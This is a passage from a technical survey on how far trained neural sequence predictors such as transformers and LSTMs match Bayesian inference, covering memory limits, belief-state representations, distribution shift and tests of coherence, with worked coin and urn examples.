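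A memoryless model cannot match the Bayesian mixture, however large its network. Suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The mixture's probability of heads approaches 0.2 on sequences from the first coin and 0.8 on sequences from the second. A memoryless model gives the same probability q in both cases. Its errors, |q − 0.2| and |q − 0.8|, sum to at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more.

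The argument extends to any fixed rule that sees only the last k symbols, although Genewein and colleagues expect much better approximations as k grows. For these two coins, a window of ten tosses is nearly enough. It fails to favour the 0.8 coin only when that coin produces five or fewer heads, which happens about 3 percent of the time.

Mikulik and colleagues tested such windows on their prediction problems and slot-machine games by replacing the LSTM with feedforward networks that saw only the last k steps of each 20-step sequence. Short windows greatly reduced performance. A window as long as the sequence restored nearly all of it on some tasks, including one with three-sided dice, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. Because a full-length window contains the whole history, this shortfall must come from the network's ability to compute the prediction or from its training.

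The design of the memory can matter as much as its size. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), networks of similar size read 16 pairs of symbols and then had to supply the partner of a given symbol. A transformer was right every time, while an LSTM was right 0.5 percent of the time, about the rate of guessing. An LSTM has to store all 16 pairs in a fixed-size memory before the given symbol appears, whereas a transformer can look up the relevant pair afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence only about something that stays fixed. That is too strong as a general claim, since the LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues matched exact Bayesian algorithms on coins whose bias switched.

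### Two hypotheses and a few memory states

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) works out exactly how to use a memory with only a few states in a problem simpler than sequence prediction, where a machine has to guess which of two known sources produces its data. After each symbol, the machine moves to one of its m memory states by a fixed rule, which may use random numbers, and its guess depends only on its current state. The aim is to minimize the long-run share of wrong guesses.

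Call the probability of a symbol under the first source divided by its probability under the second the symbol's likelihood ratio. Let γ be the largest such ratio divided by the smallest, and let π₀ and π₁ be the prior probabilities of the two sources. The lowest achievable error is

P* = [2√(π₀π₁γᵐ⁻¹) − 1] / (γᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

provided that γᵐ⁻¹ is at least as large as the ratio of the larger prior to the smaller. At exactly that value, P* equals the smaller prior, which is the error of always guessing the likelier source. With equal priors, the numerator is γ^((m−1)/2) − 1, which is also a factor of the denominator, so the formula reduces to

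P* = 1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1)

For coins with biases 0.8 and 0.2, heads has a likelihood ratio of 4 and tails has 1/4, so γ = 16 and P* = 1/(4ᵐ⁻¹ + 1). One state gives an error of 1/2. Two states give 1/5, which a machine can achieve by remembering the last toss and guessing the coin that favours it. Three states give 1/17 and four give 1/65.

The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) outlines why no machine can do better. For each state i, let λᵢ be the share of time the machine spends there with the 0.8 coin, divided by the share with the 0.2 coin. Number the states in increasing order of λ and draw a line between any two neighbours, i and i+1. With either coin, the machine crosses this line upwards as often as downwards in the long run. Replacing the 0.2 coin with the 0.8 coin multiplies the probability of any move by at most 4 and at least 1/4. It therefore multiplies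 the rate of upward crossings by at most 4λᵢ and the rate of downward crossings by at least λᵢ₊₁/4. Since the two rates stay equal, λᵢ₊₁ ≤ 16λᵢ. Across all m states, λ grows by a factor of at most 16ᵐ⁻¹, so the odds of a correct guess with one coin, times those with the other, are also at most 16ᵐ⁻¹. If the two error rates are equal, the odds are at most 4ᵐ⁻¹ to 1, which gives the formula.

An obvious design is a counter that moves up one state on heads and down one on tails, and stays put when it can go no further. For these coins, the Bayesian log-odds are the number of heads minus the number of tails, times ln 4, so the counter does Bayesian updating with the log-odds clipped to a small range. With three states and the 0.8 coin, it spends time in the bottom, middle and top states in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. If it guesses at random in the middle state, its error is (1 + 2)/21 = 1/7, more than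 twice the optimum.

Hellman and Cover reduce the error by making the end states hard to leave. When a toss points away from an end state, the machine moves only with a small probability δ. The ratio becomes 1 : 4δ : 16, and as δ shrinks, the error approaches 1/17. No machine reaches this limit, because a machine with δ = 0 would never leave an end state. The plain counter with an even number m of states has error 1/(4^(m/2) + 1), so it needs almost twice as many states for the same accuracy.

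This optimal rule differs from Bayesian updating by more than rounding. In the top state of the three-state machine, the correct Bayesian odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 16 to 1, and one tail should lower them to 4 to 1. With δ = 0.01, the machine instead stays in the top state after 99 out of 100 tails. If the sources have more than two symbols, the machine changes state only on the symbols with the highest and lowest likelihood ratios, even though a Bayesian would also learn from the others.

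Storing the exact Bayesian statistic for as many tosses as memory allows is worse still. According to *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a machine that counts the heads in a fixed number n of tosses needs a number of states proportional to n², so its error falls exponentially only in the square root of the number of states. The error of Hellman and Cover's machine falls exponentially in the number of states itself, because the machine waits for rare, informative events.

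With δ = 0.01, a machine in the wrong end state needs 125 tosses on average to leave it, which would be too long for a sequence of 100. The optimum also depends on random moves, whereas a recurrent network with frozen weights is normally deterministic. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, showed that for any given pair of sources, a fixed number of extra memory bits more than makes up for the lack of randomness. That number has no upper limit across all pairs of sources.

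The result is also robust to an adversary. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary choose a new distribution for each symbol from a set that belongs to the true hypothesis. If the adversary can use any bias from 0 to 0.2 under one hypothesis and from 0.8 to 1 under the other, their theorem gives the same optimal error as for fixed biases of 0.2 and 0.8.

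### Transformers that add up evidence in parallel

A transformer has the whole history in its input, so its limits are different. Bayesian updating is sequential because the effect of each new symbol depends on the current posterior. An attention layer instead sums weighted contributions from all positions at once. Researchers have studied this mismatch on *hidden Markov sources*, which move at random between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step.

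One such family, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. It then emits the symbol that belongs to its new state with probability α, and each of the other two symbols with probability (1 − α)/2. Each network trains on a single source with fixed x and α, so the only unknown is the current state. The posterior over the states consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories form a fractal.

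Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern inside a transformer. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the exact posterior, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the posteriors among the histories and fitted the map again, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the match is not explained by a flexible fit.

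For a second source, many different posteriors give the same next-symbol prediction. The network still represented these posteriors differently, with the distinctions spread over several layers. Distances between its internal states correlated much more strongly with distances between posteriors (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked how a transformer computes these posteriors. They examined one-layer transformers after the attention step but before the feedforward step, and found a different fractal there. To predict its shape, they replaced the Bayesian update with a sum that attention can compute:

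r = P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state, zₛ is the symbol at position s, and P(S) gives the long-run probabilities, which are 1/3 each. Each term in the sum is the correction for one symbol, calculated as if it were the only one observed. For Mess3, the correction for a symbol n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, because the source may have changed state since then.

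For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first symbol raises the probability of its own state from 0.333 to 0.6 under both rules. If the symbol occurs again, Bayes' rule gives 0.735 and the sum gives 0.747. After a long run of the same symbol, the Bayesian probability levels off at 0.818 and the sum at 0.926. The sum is overconfident because it counts twice the evidence that neighbouring symbols share about the state. With α = 0.9, two identical symbols bring the sum to 1.21, which is too large to be a probability.

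The trained networks matched the equation in some detail. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, attention was multiplied by about 0.55 with each step of distance, as 1 − 3x predicts, and hardly depended on the symbols themselves. Attention's contributions fell into three groups, one for each symbol, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. If x is greater than 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so successive corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a network with one attention head failed to form the right pattern. With two heads, one added corrections and the other subtracted them. The initial representations of the first two positions had the opposite sign to the one predicted, which Piotrowski and colleagues cannot explain.

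The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6. A short calculation shows that, for x = 0.15, the sum yields valid probabilities after every history only if α lies between 0.18 and 0.63, which may explain this. But these limits depend on x, so the close agreement between the two ranges may be partly a coincidence.

Piotrowski and colleagues derived the equation from the form of attention, not by minimizing the loss, so it is also not a projection in the sense above. A sum fitted to minimize the loss would presumably shrink the corrections to avoid counting evidence twice. Shrinking them matters less in the network because its feedforward step transforms the intermediate pattern into one close to the exact posterior. The limit on attention therefore affects the intermediate computation more than the final prediction.

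### A hidden structure that two layers miss

On Feder and Urbanke's 16-symbol source, by contrast, small networks made clearly worse predictions. Each sequence from this source has a new table that matches hidden pairs to symbols. The researchers trained each network size twice, with different random seeds. The table below gives the extra loss, in bits, on the last of 1,024 predictions, compared with a predictor that knows the source.

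| Layers | Training sequences | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The extra loss is 0.038 bits for the full Bayesian predictor and 0.124 bits for the one that treats the symbols as one ordinary chain. The two-layer networks are close to 0.124 bits after the shorter training, but one of them is slightly below it after the longer training. That network must use at least some of the hidden structure, so the resemblance to Bayesian inference under a simpler model is only approximate.

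The full Bayesian predictor, which has to infer the table, loses only 27.5 bits more over the whole sequence than a predictor given the table at the start. After the shorter training, the two-layer networks lose 105 to 108 bits more than the full Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the calculation needs depth, because a network has to count which symbols follow which, then compare these counts to work out which symbols share a hidden value, and only then predict. They have not checked this explanation against the networks' internals.

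They vary the amount of training to distinguish limited capacity from incomplete training. If a network can represent the Bayesian predictor, they expect its excess loss to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences. In the first eight-layer run, doubling the training reduced the excess from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. With two layers, four times as much training reduced it only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which they interpret as a lower limit set by capacity.

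The results from the four-layer networks weaken that reading. The two runs differed only in random seed, yet one ended with almost twice the extra loss of the other. The worse run barely improved with more training, although the better run shows that the same architecture can represent a better predictor. A plateau in the loss can therefore come from the optimizer, which may also explain the plateau in the two-layer networks. The extended runs also kept the low learning rate from the end of the original training, which may have slowed progress.

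### Limited inference and human errors

Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why people depart from Bayes' rule in opposite directions. In some experiments people underweight prior probabilities (*base-rate neglect*), and in others they underweight new evidence (*conservatism*). *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that both biases come from a learned function with limited capacity that maps a question directly to an answer. Experience tunes this function so that its answers are close to the true posterior on average, which makes them more accurate for common questions than for rare ones.

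An extreme case shows how one limit can produce both biases. A ball comes from urn A or urn B, and a network must estimate the probability that it came from A, given the base rate of A and the ball's colour. Suppose that the base rate is either 0.1 or 0.9, and that 60 percent of the balls in A and 40 percent of those in B are red. If the base rate is 0.9, the correct probability is 0.93 after a red ball and 0.86 after a ball of another colour. A network that can use only one of the two inputs does best with the base rate, which gives a loss of 0.47 bits per question, compared with 0.97 for the colour. When the base rate is 0.9, this network outputs 0.9 whatever the colour, which is conservatism.

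Now suppose the base rate is 0.4 or 0.6, and 90 percent of the balls in A and 10 percent of those in B are red. With the same capacity and training objective, the network does best by using the colour. It therefore shows base-rate neglect, because it outputs 0.9 after every red ball, although the correct answer is 0.93 for the higher base rate and 0.86 for the lower one.

The theory therefore predicts that changing the mix of questions should change the bias. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in a new experiment and found that they could control which kind of information people underweighted by varying the questions they asked. This is stronger support than a fit to earlier results, because the experimenters set the mix themselves and the prediction could have failed. The experiment does not show that people lack the capacity for exact inference, since someone with ample capacity but little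 practice could also learn to rely on whichever information had been more useful.

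## Inputs outside the training distribution

A network can have enough capacity, train to a tiny excess loss, and still predict badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Errors on impossible histories don't affect the training loss, and errors on rare ones add very little to it. For example, a 2-nat error after a history with a probability of 10⁻⁶ adds only 0.000002 nats to the loss.

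*Position* (2024), a paper on what a low loss leaves undetermined in language models, introduces the term *ε-non-identifiable* for a property that a predictor p has but some predictor q lacks, even though the divergence from p to q is at most ε. The paper's example is in-context learning. For a predictor that can learn from its context, there is a nearly equivalent one that cannot, because the two differ only on very rare sequences. Unlimited training data would not remove the ambiguity, because the divergence is already an average over all the sequences the source could produce.

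### A bound for shifted tests

Some guarantee survives if the test tasks are not too different from the training tasks. Suppose that the test draws tasks from a distribution μ, while training drew them from P. Let Z(τ) be the network's mean squared distance from the Bayesian prediction on sequences from task τ, and let s be the average of Z over the training tasks. The ratio r(τ) = μ(τ)/P(τ) is how many times more often the test draws a task than training did. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

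E_μ[Z] = E_P[rZ] ≤ √(E_P[r²] · E_P[Z²])

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so Z² ≤ Z and the last factor is at most s. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² between the test and training distributions is E_P[r²] − 1. Therefore

E_μ[Z] ≤ √((1 + χ²)s)

If a network has a root-mean-square error of 0.007 in training, s is 0.00005. Suppose training used all biases equally and the test uses only coins with biases between 0.85 and 0.95. Then r is 10 on a tenth of the training coins, 1 + χ² is 10, and the bound on the root-mean-square test error is 0.15. The ε/w argument for a group of tasks gives a bound of 0.022, so it is much tighter when the maximum of r is modest.

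The chi-squared bound is useful when r has no maximum but is rarely large, though it can be infinite even for mild shifts. For example, the prior behind the rule that adds half a head and half a tail has a density proportional to 1/√(τ(1 − τ)). Its χ² relative to the uniform prior is infinite because the integral of r² diverges at both ends. Yet the two priors give similar predictions, 0.77 and 0.75 after eight heads in ten tosses.

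Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, use this argument for networks that predict the value of an unknown function. If function values lie between −R and R, the expected squared distance from the true value on test tasks is at most

4R√((1 + χ²)E) + 2B

Here E is the network's excess squared error over the Bayesian predictor in training, and B is the Bayesian predictor's mean squared distance from the true value on the test tasks. Only the first term contains χ², and a large enough network with enough training data can make that term arbitrarily small. The second term remains even if the network matches the Bayesian predictor exactly. Ma and colleagues prove that, for the functions they study, B shrinks at the best possible rate as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

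They also trained a 24-layer transformer on functions of five inputs built from random coefficients between −1 and 1. When they drew some of the test coefficients from 0 to 1 instead, the errors stayed close to those without a shift. The bound allows a much larger increase in error, since halving the range of one coefficient doubles 1 + χ², and halving the ranges of ten independent coefficients multiplies it by 1,024.

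Yan and colleagues make a similar assumption in their 2026 work on statistical estimates. Their network reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance, and its confidence intervals have the right coverage, if χ² stays bounded as the datasets grow. This assumption covers tests where the quantity to estimate is always the same, such as the average effect of a treatment, if the simulator had a positive probability of selecting that quantity in training.

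### A fair coin among biased ones

If the test task is absent from training, χ² is infinite, and there are two separate questions: what exact Bayesian inference would do with the wrong prior, and whether the network does the same. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár illustrates this with coins in an online note, *A Research Question*. Half the training coins land heads with probability 2/3 and half with probability 1/3, but the test coin is fair.

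A head is twice as likely from the 2/3 coin as from the 1/3 coin, so each head doubles the posterior odds of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails, the odds are 2^(h−t) to 1. With equal counts, the Bayesian prediction is 1/2. A lead of two heads raises it to 0.6, and a lead of four raises it to 0.647, close to the limit of 2/3.

When a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the lead of heads over tails, or tails over heads, tends to grow. It is at least four in about 76 percent of sequences after 100 tosses, and in about 98 percent after 10,000. The exact Bayesian predictor is therefore nearly certain of one of its two coins most of the time, though both are wrong, and it switches to favoring the other whenever the lead crosses zero. When it predicts 2/3 or 1/3, it loses 1.085 bits per toss on average, compared with 1 bit for a constant prediction of 1/2. An equal mixture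 of the two coins would give the correct probability of 1/2, but Bayes' rule does not keep their weights equal.

Usually one training task is closest in divergence to the true source, and the posterior concentrates on it. Here the two coins are equally close, so the posterior never concentrates on either.

The training loss does little to determine whether a network imitates these swings. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses about 8 percent of the time, but the training coins do so only about 0.02 percent of the time. If a network answered 0.9 after every such history, instead of the Bayesian 0.5, its excess loss would rise by about 0.0001 nats.

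A network could also do better than the Bayesian predictor on the fair coin with almost no increase in training loss. About 1 percent of training sequences have between 45 and 55 heads in 100 tosses, compared with 73 percent of sequences from a fair coin. A network that predicted 1/2 after every such sequence would add less than 0.0006 nats to its training loss on the next toss.

The chi-squared argument also applies to histories instead of tasks, because the training coins give every history a positive probability. For 100 tosses, 1 + χ² is about 119. If the network's root-mean-square error on the next toss is 0.007 in training, the bound allows an error of up to 0.28 on the fair coin. This doesn't exclude a constant answer of 1/2, which is never more than 1/6 from the Bayesian prediction. *A Research Question* leaves open whether a trained network would match exact Bayesian inference, do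 better or fail completely.

### Transformers that keep the wrong model

Feder and Urbanke ran a similar experiment. They trained a two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, then tested it on 4,096 sequences from a coin with a bias of 0.4. The posterior should settle on the 0.2 coin, which gives a long-run extra loss of 0.151 bits per toss compared with someone who knows the bias. After 256 tosses, the transformer's extra loss was 0.130 bits. A constant prediction of about 0.21 would give the same loss, so the network makes nearly the same error as the Bayesian predictor but is slightly less certain.

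Another test switched the coin's bias from 0.2 to 0.8 without warning. After 128 tosses at 0.2, an exact Bayesian predictor with the two-coin prior has seen about 77 more tails than heads, and it favours the wrong coin until about 128 tosses of the 0.8 coin cancel this lead. The transformer was also slow to adapt, but 100 tosses after the change its extra loss was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's. A transformer trained on uniform biases stayed within 0.009 bits of the Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior throughout these tests.

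Their most demanding tests used a 64-symbol version of their source with two independent chains, in which the table matching pairs of values to symbols was the same in all training sequences. For the test, the researchers permuted the symbols at random. The permuted sequences still come from a Markov chain, but according to the old table the two values no longer evolve independently. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior can only fit two separate chains. Write U and V for the current pair as the old table gives it, and U′ and V′ for the next. In the long run, the extra loss per symbol approaches

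H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, for someone who knows B. The difference is the information that two separate chains cannot use. For one set of sources, the formula gives 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. An ordinary Bayesian model of 64-symbol chains would eventually learn the permuted source, but the transformer showed no sign of switching to one.

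In another test, the researchers replaced the transition probabilities of one or both chains after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor's losses add across the two chains, so replacing both should raise the expected loss exactly twice as much as replacing one. After 1,024 symbols, the increase from one replacement was 0.173 bits, and the transformer's increase from two was 0.350 bits. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the chains separately and symmetrically would show this doubling, so the agreement in the size of the loss is better evidence than the doubling.

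The table gives the extra loss per prediction in bits, after 256 tosses for coins and 1,024 symbols for pairs.

| Training sources | Test source | Exact Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, 0.2 or 0.8 | Coin, 0.4 | 0.151 | 0.130 |
| Coins, uniform | Coin, 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Coins, 0.2 or 0.8 | Coin, 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
| Coins, uniform | Coin, 0.2 for 128 tosses, then 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.276 |
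| Pairs, fixed table | Permuted symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Pairs, fixed table | Both chains replaced after 256 symbols | 0.417 | 0.416 |

In the tests with pairs, the two sets of predictions matched closely, as did the losses, with a divergence between the predictions below 0.005 bits after 1,024 symbols. The match was worse earlier in the sequence. After 32 permuted symbols, the two-layer transformer's loss was 0.209 bits above the Bayesian predictor's, while the losses of two four-layer transformers were only about 0.062 bits above it, so part of the early gap comes from limited capacity.

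### Unfamiliar switching times and longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues got more mixed results in their coin-switching experiments. They trained some networks on switching times from the PTW prior, which favours the midpoints of the sequence and its halves, and others on switching times from the LIN prior, which allows a switch anywhere. They then tested both groups on segments with lengths drawn uniformly between 1 and 256. The LIN-trained networks closely matched the exact LIN algorithm, as they had in training. The PTW-trained networks had slightly lower losses than exact PTW, and those that imitated PTW best in training seemed to do worst on the new segments. A less accurate copy of the Bayesian predictor can thus do better when the prior is wrong.

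Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on sequences of 256 tosses and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All architectures fell further behind PTW as the sequences grew. LSTMs, with or without an added memory stack, did best. In one example with 512 tosses, the transformer had trouble from toss 256 onwards, while the recurrent networks remained stable.

Much of the gap between the networks and PTW at toss 256 reflects a different prior rather than a breakdown in the networks' Bayesian calculation. The training distribution assigns no probability to a 257th toss, so there is no unique Bayesian prediction for it. PTW for 512 tosses assigns probability 1/2 to a switch at toss 256, but training on 256 tosses did not reward the networks for learning this. When no switch came, all the networks except the transformer predicted better than PTW, and when a switch did come, the networks'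 predictions had allowed for it less than PTW's.

*Universal priors* (2026) finds that transformers tested on a different number of observations than in training behaved like Bayesian predictors with an *α-posterior*, which raises the likelihood to a power α before multiplying it by the prior. For a coin, this counts each toss as α tosses, so the add-one rule for h heads in n tosses becomes (αh + 1)/(αn + 2). With α = 0.1, 80 heads in 100 tosses would give 0.75, the same as the usual rule gives for eight heads in ten, instead of 0.794. An attention layer might produce something similar, because a weighted average preserves the proportion of heads but not the number of tosses. *Universal priors* derives the α-posterior under a specific model of how networks handle new lengths, and reports that it fits the experiments well.

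### Function families absent from training

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tested transformers on whole families of functions left out of training. Each function took ten inputs and returned a weighted sum of ten products, such as x₁x₄ or x₃². There are 55 possible products of two inputs, and so about 29 billion possible sets of ten. They fixed between 10 and 5,000 of these sets before training and drew new weights for every sequence.

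A Bayesian predictor with this prior assigns probability only to the training sets. The outputs contain no noise, so any set of ten products can typically fit the first ten examples exactly. If the function uses a new set, the eleventh example typically rules out every training set, and the posterior is undefined (0/0). Prompts have up to 124 examples, and for the rest of the prompt there is no Bayesian prediction to compare with the network's.

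Transformers trained on few sets did poorly on new ones. With more sets, they approached the accuracy of Lasso, a standard method that fits weights to all 55 products but favours solutions with few non-zero weights. They also came to resemble a transformer trained on all possible sets, which Panwar and colleagues used in place of the exact Bayesian predictor for the full distribution. Their errors on the training sets rose until they were about the same as on new ones. The transformers depart more clearly from the prior in the training data on the training sets, because the Bayesian prediction exists there and is more accurate than theirs.

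Panwar and colleagues also repeated the noisy linear regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where the Bayesian prediction always exists, and saw the same change from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks grew. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, the final networks matched neither predictor on new tasks. All of these networks had close to zero loss on the training tasks, so that loss did not indicate how well they would do on new ones.

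### Why some networks follow the Bayesian predictor

The improbability of the test sequences under the training distribution explains only some of these results. The transformer trained on two coins departed from the Bayesian predictor on a coin with a bias of 0.4, which typically gives about 102 heads in 256 tosses. For the 0.2 coin, that count is eight standard deviations above the mean. When the training biases were uniform, every count was equally common in training, and the network stayed close to the Bayesian predictor. But the transformer also followed the Bayesian predictor on the permuted symbols, which are far more improbable. On these sequences, the Bayesian predictor loses about 2.3 bits more per symbol than a predictor given the source, so over 1,024 symbols their probability is more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ times lower under the training distribution than under the source.

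Shared structure may account for the difference. Feder and Urbanke describe Bayesian prediction as collecting a summary, such as a table of counts, and then turning it into probabilities. They suggest that attention layers do the first step and feedforward layers the second. An unusual sequence can still have a summary that is common in training. When a coin changes bias halfway, the order of the tosses is very unusual for a uniform coin, but the total number of heads is not, so a network that has learned to use only the total will make the usual prediction. Similarly, the permuted symbols still produce two ordinary-looking tables of transitions, one for each value in the pair. With the 0.4 coin, however, the summary itself is unusual for a network trained on two coins. This explanation fits the results, but Feder and Urbanke did not look for these summaries inside their networks.

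Architecture also matters. In the length tests of Genewein and colleagues, the LSTMs degraded less than the transformer, although all networks had the same training and test data. A transformer compares positions that may be far apart, and this one's training included no distances of more than 255 steps.

Other shifts harm the network but would not affect exact Bayesian inference. In linear regression, the posterior depends on the inputs in the prompt but not on the distribution they were drawn from. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that a simplified transformer can still move away from the Bayesian prediction when that distribution changes, because its attention weights incorporate the covariance of the training inputs.

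Suppose x is one-dimensional, y = wx plus noise, and the training inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. With many examples, the average of xy is close to w, so a network can use that average as its estimate. If the test inputs are twice as large, the average of xy is close to 4w, and the network overestimates w by a factor of four. Ridge regression divides by the sum of x² in the prompt plus a constant, so its estimate remains close to w. The two methods give nearly the same results on long prompts from the training distribution, so minimizing the training loss does little to favor the one that still works when the inputs change.

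## Whether every predictor counts as Bayesian

A network on a training plateau, or one with too little memory, often predicts roughly like a Bayesian with a different prior. That description is informative only if some predictors don't match any prior, even roughly. Whether such predictors exist depends on which hypotheses the prior may cover.

### A prior for any rule

Any sequence predictor ρ could also serve as a source of data, because the probabilities it gives to all sequences of a given length sum to 1. Ryabko notes in *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) that predictors and data sources are "objects of the same kind". If a task distribution always selects ρ as the source, the Bayes mixture is ρ itself, so ρ has no excess loss.

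This prior leaves nothing to learn, but requiring one that leaves something to learn still excludes no predictor. Each hypothesis can be one complete sequence x that occurs with certainty, with prior weight ρ(x). Bayes' rule then deletes the sequences that contradict the tosses so far and rescales the rest. For example, the one-toss rule, the best available to a predictor that remembers only the latest toss, gives that toss a probability of 2/3 of repeating. For three tosses, the sequences that start with heads get prior weights of 2/9 for HHH, 1/9 for HHT, 1/18 for HTH and 1/9 for HTT. After a first head, only these four remain. The two with a second head hold two thirds of the remaining weight, so the posterior predictive probability of a second head is 2/3, the same as under the one-toss rule.

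The same construction works for an untrained network, or for a rule that raises the probability of heads after every tail. No observation could show that a predictor is not Bayesian in this sense.

### Fixing the hypotheses in advance

The claim that every predictor counts as Bayesian can fail if the hypotheses are fixed before looking at the predictor and only their weights can vary. For coins, the hypotheses are the biases from 0 to 1. Each bias gives the same probability to every order of the same tosses, so every mixture of biases does too, a property called exchangeability. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that any exchangeable distribution over infinite sequences of tosses is a mixture of biases under some prior.

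The word "infinite" matters because a finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of coin tosses. Suppose someone draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn with one red and one black ball. The two possible orders each have probability 1/2, so the sequence is exchangeable. But the two balls never match, while any coin gives two matching tosses at least half the time, so no mixture of coins behaves this way.

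The one-toss rule fails the test:

ρ(HHTT) = 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27

ρ(HTHT) = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54

A mixture of coins gives both sequences the same probability, the average of τ²(1 − τ)² under the prior. So no prior over biases yields the one-toss rule.

The one-toss rule does count as Bayesian if the hypotheses include Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues use Persi Diaconis and David Freedman's counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for these chains. It requires that a sequence's probability depend only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other one, and that every symbol keep recurring. The one-toss rule satisfies both conditions. Its prior puts all its weight on a single chain, which repeats its last symbol with probability 2/3. A predictor can therefore fail to be Bayesian only relative to a class of hypotheses, and something other than the predictor's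 own behaviour, such as the training tasks, has to determine that class.

### The martingale condition

Checking every order of a long sequence is impossible. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability that is easier to measure. Given a history of n tosses, the probability of heads must be the same for the next toss as for any later one:

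P(xₙ₊ₖ = heads | history) = P(xₙ₊₁ = heads | history)

This follows from swapping the two positions. Equivalently, the current prediction must equal the average of the predictions the predictor would make after each possible outcome of the next toss, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to those outcomes. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

After one head, the add-one rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the expected probability after the next toss is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The one-toss rule also gives 2/3 for the next toss, but it implies 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 for the toss after that and 14/27 for the following one. Its forecasts get closer to 1/2 for later tosses, although no new data have arrived.

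A gambler could exploit the drift. Suppose a trader accepts the one-toss rule's prices and, after a first head, buys a ticket from the gambler that pays 1 if the third toss is heads. The rule gives the second and third tosses the same probability of heads, so the ticket costs 2/3. The trader also makes a side bet on the second toss that wins 2/9 on tails and loses 1/9 on heads, which is fair at the rule's odds. After the second toss, the trader sells the ticket back at the new price, which is 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. The trader loses a total of 1/9 whichever way the second toss lands. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

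*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to any procedure that makes predictions and updates on data. A procedure is *coherent* for a given history, target and update if its current prediction equals its expected prediction after the update. The largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of initial wealth, where D is the total variation distance between these two predictions. In the example, D is 1/9, so the loss can reach a tenth of initial wealth.

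They also define an *incoherence ratio*, the squared systematic shift in a prediction divided by the variance of the updated predictions. The one-toss rule's prediction shifts by 1/9 on average, and its updated predictions have a variance of 2/81, so its ratio is 1/2. An exact Bayesian's ratio is 0. Estimating the ratio requires only the procedure's own predictions and updates, with no Bayesian model for comparison.

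Incoherence and inaccuracy are separate failings. Reason and colleagues studied approximate models that choose which data to collect next. Several formulas for the value of new data agree if a model is coherent, but for every approximate model tested, they often led to different choices. How much harm these disagreements did depended mainly on how accurate the models were.

A predictor can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. One example is a rule that starts at 1/2, moves halfway to 1 after each head, and moves halfway to 0 after each tail. From a prediction p, the expected next prediction is p(1 + p)/2 + (1 − p)p/2 = p, so the condition holds after every history. But the rule gives HHT probability 3/64 and THH probability 5/64, because it weights recent tosses more heavily, which no mixture of coins does.

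### Suboptimal for one prior or dominated for all

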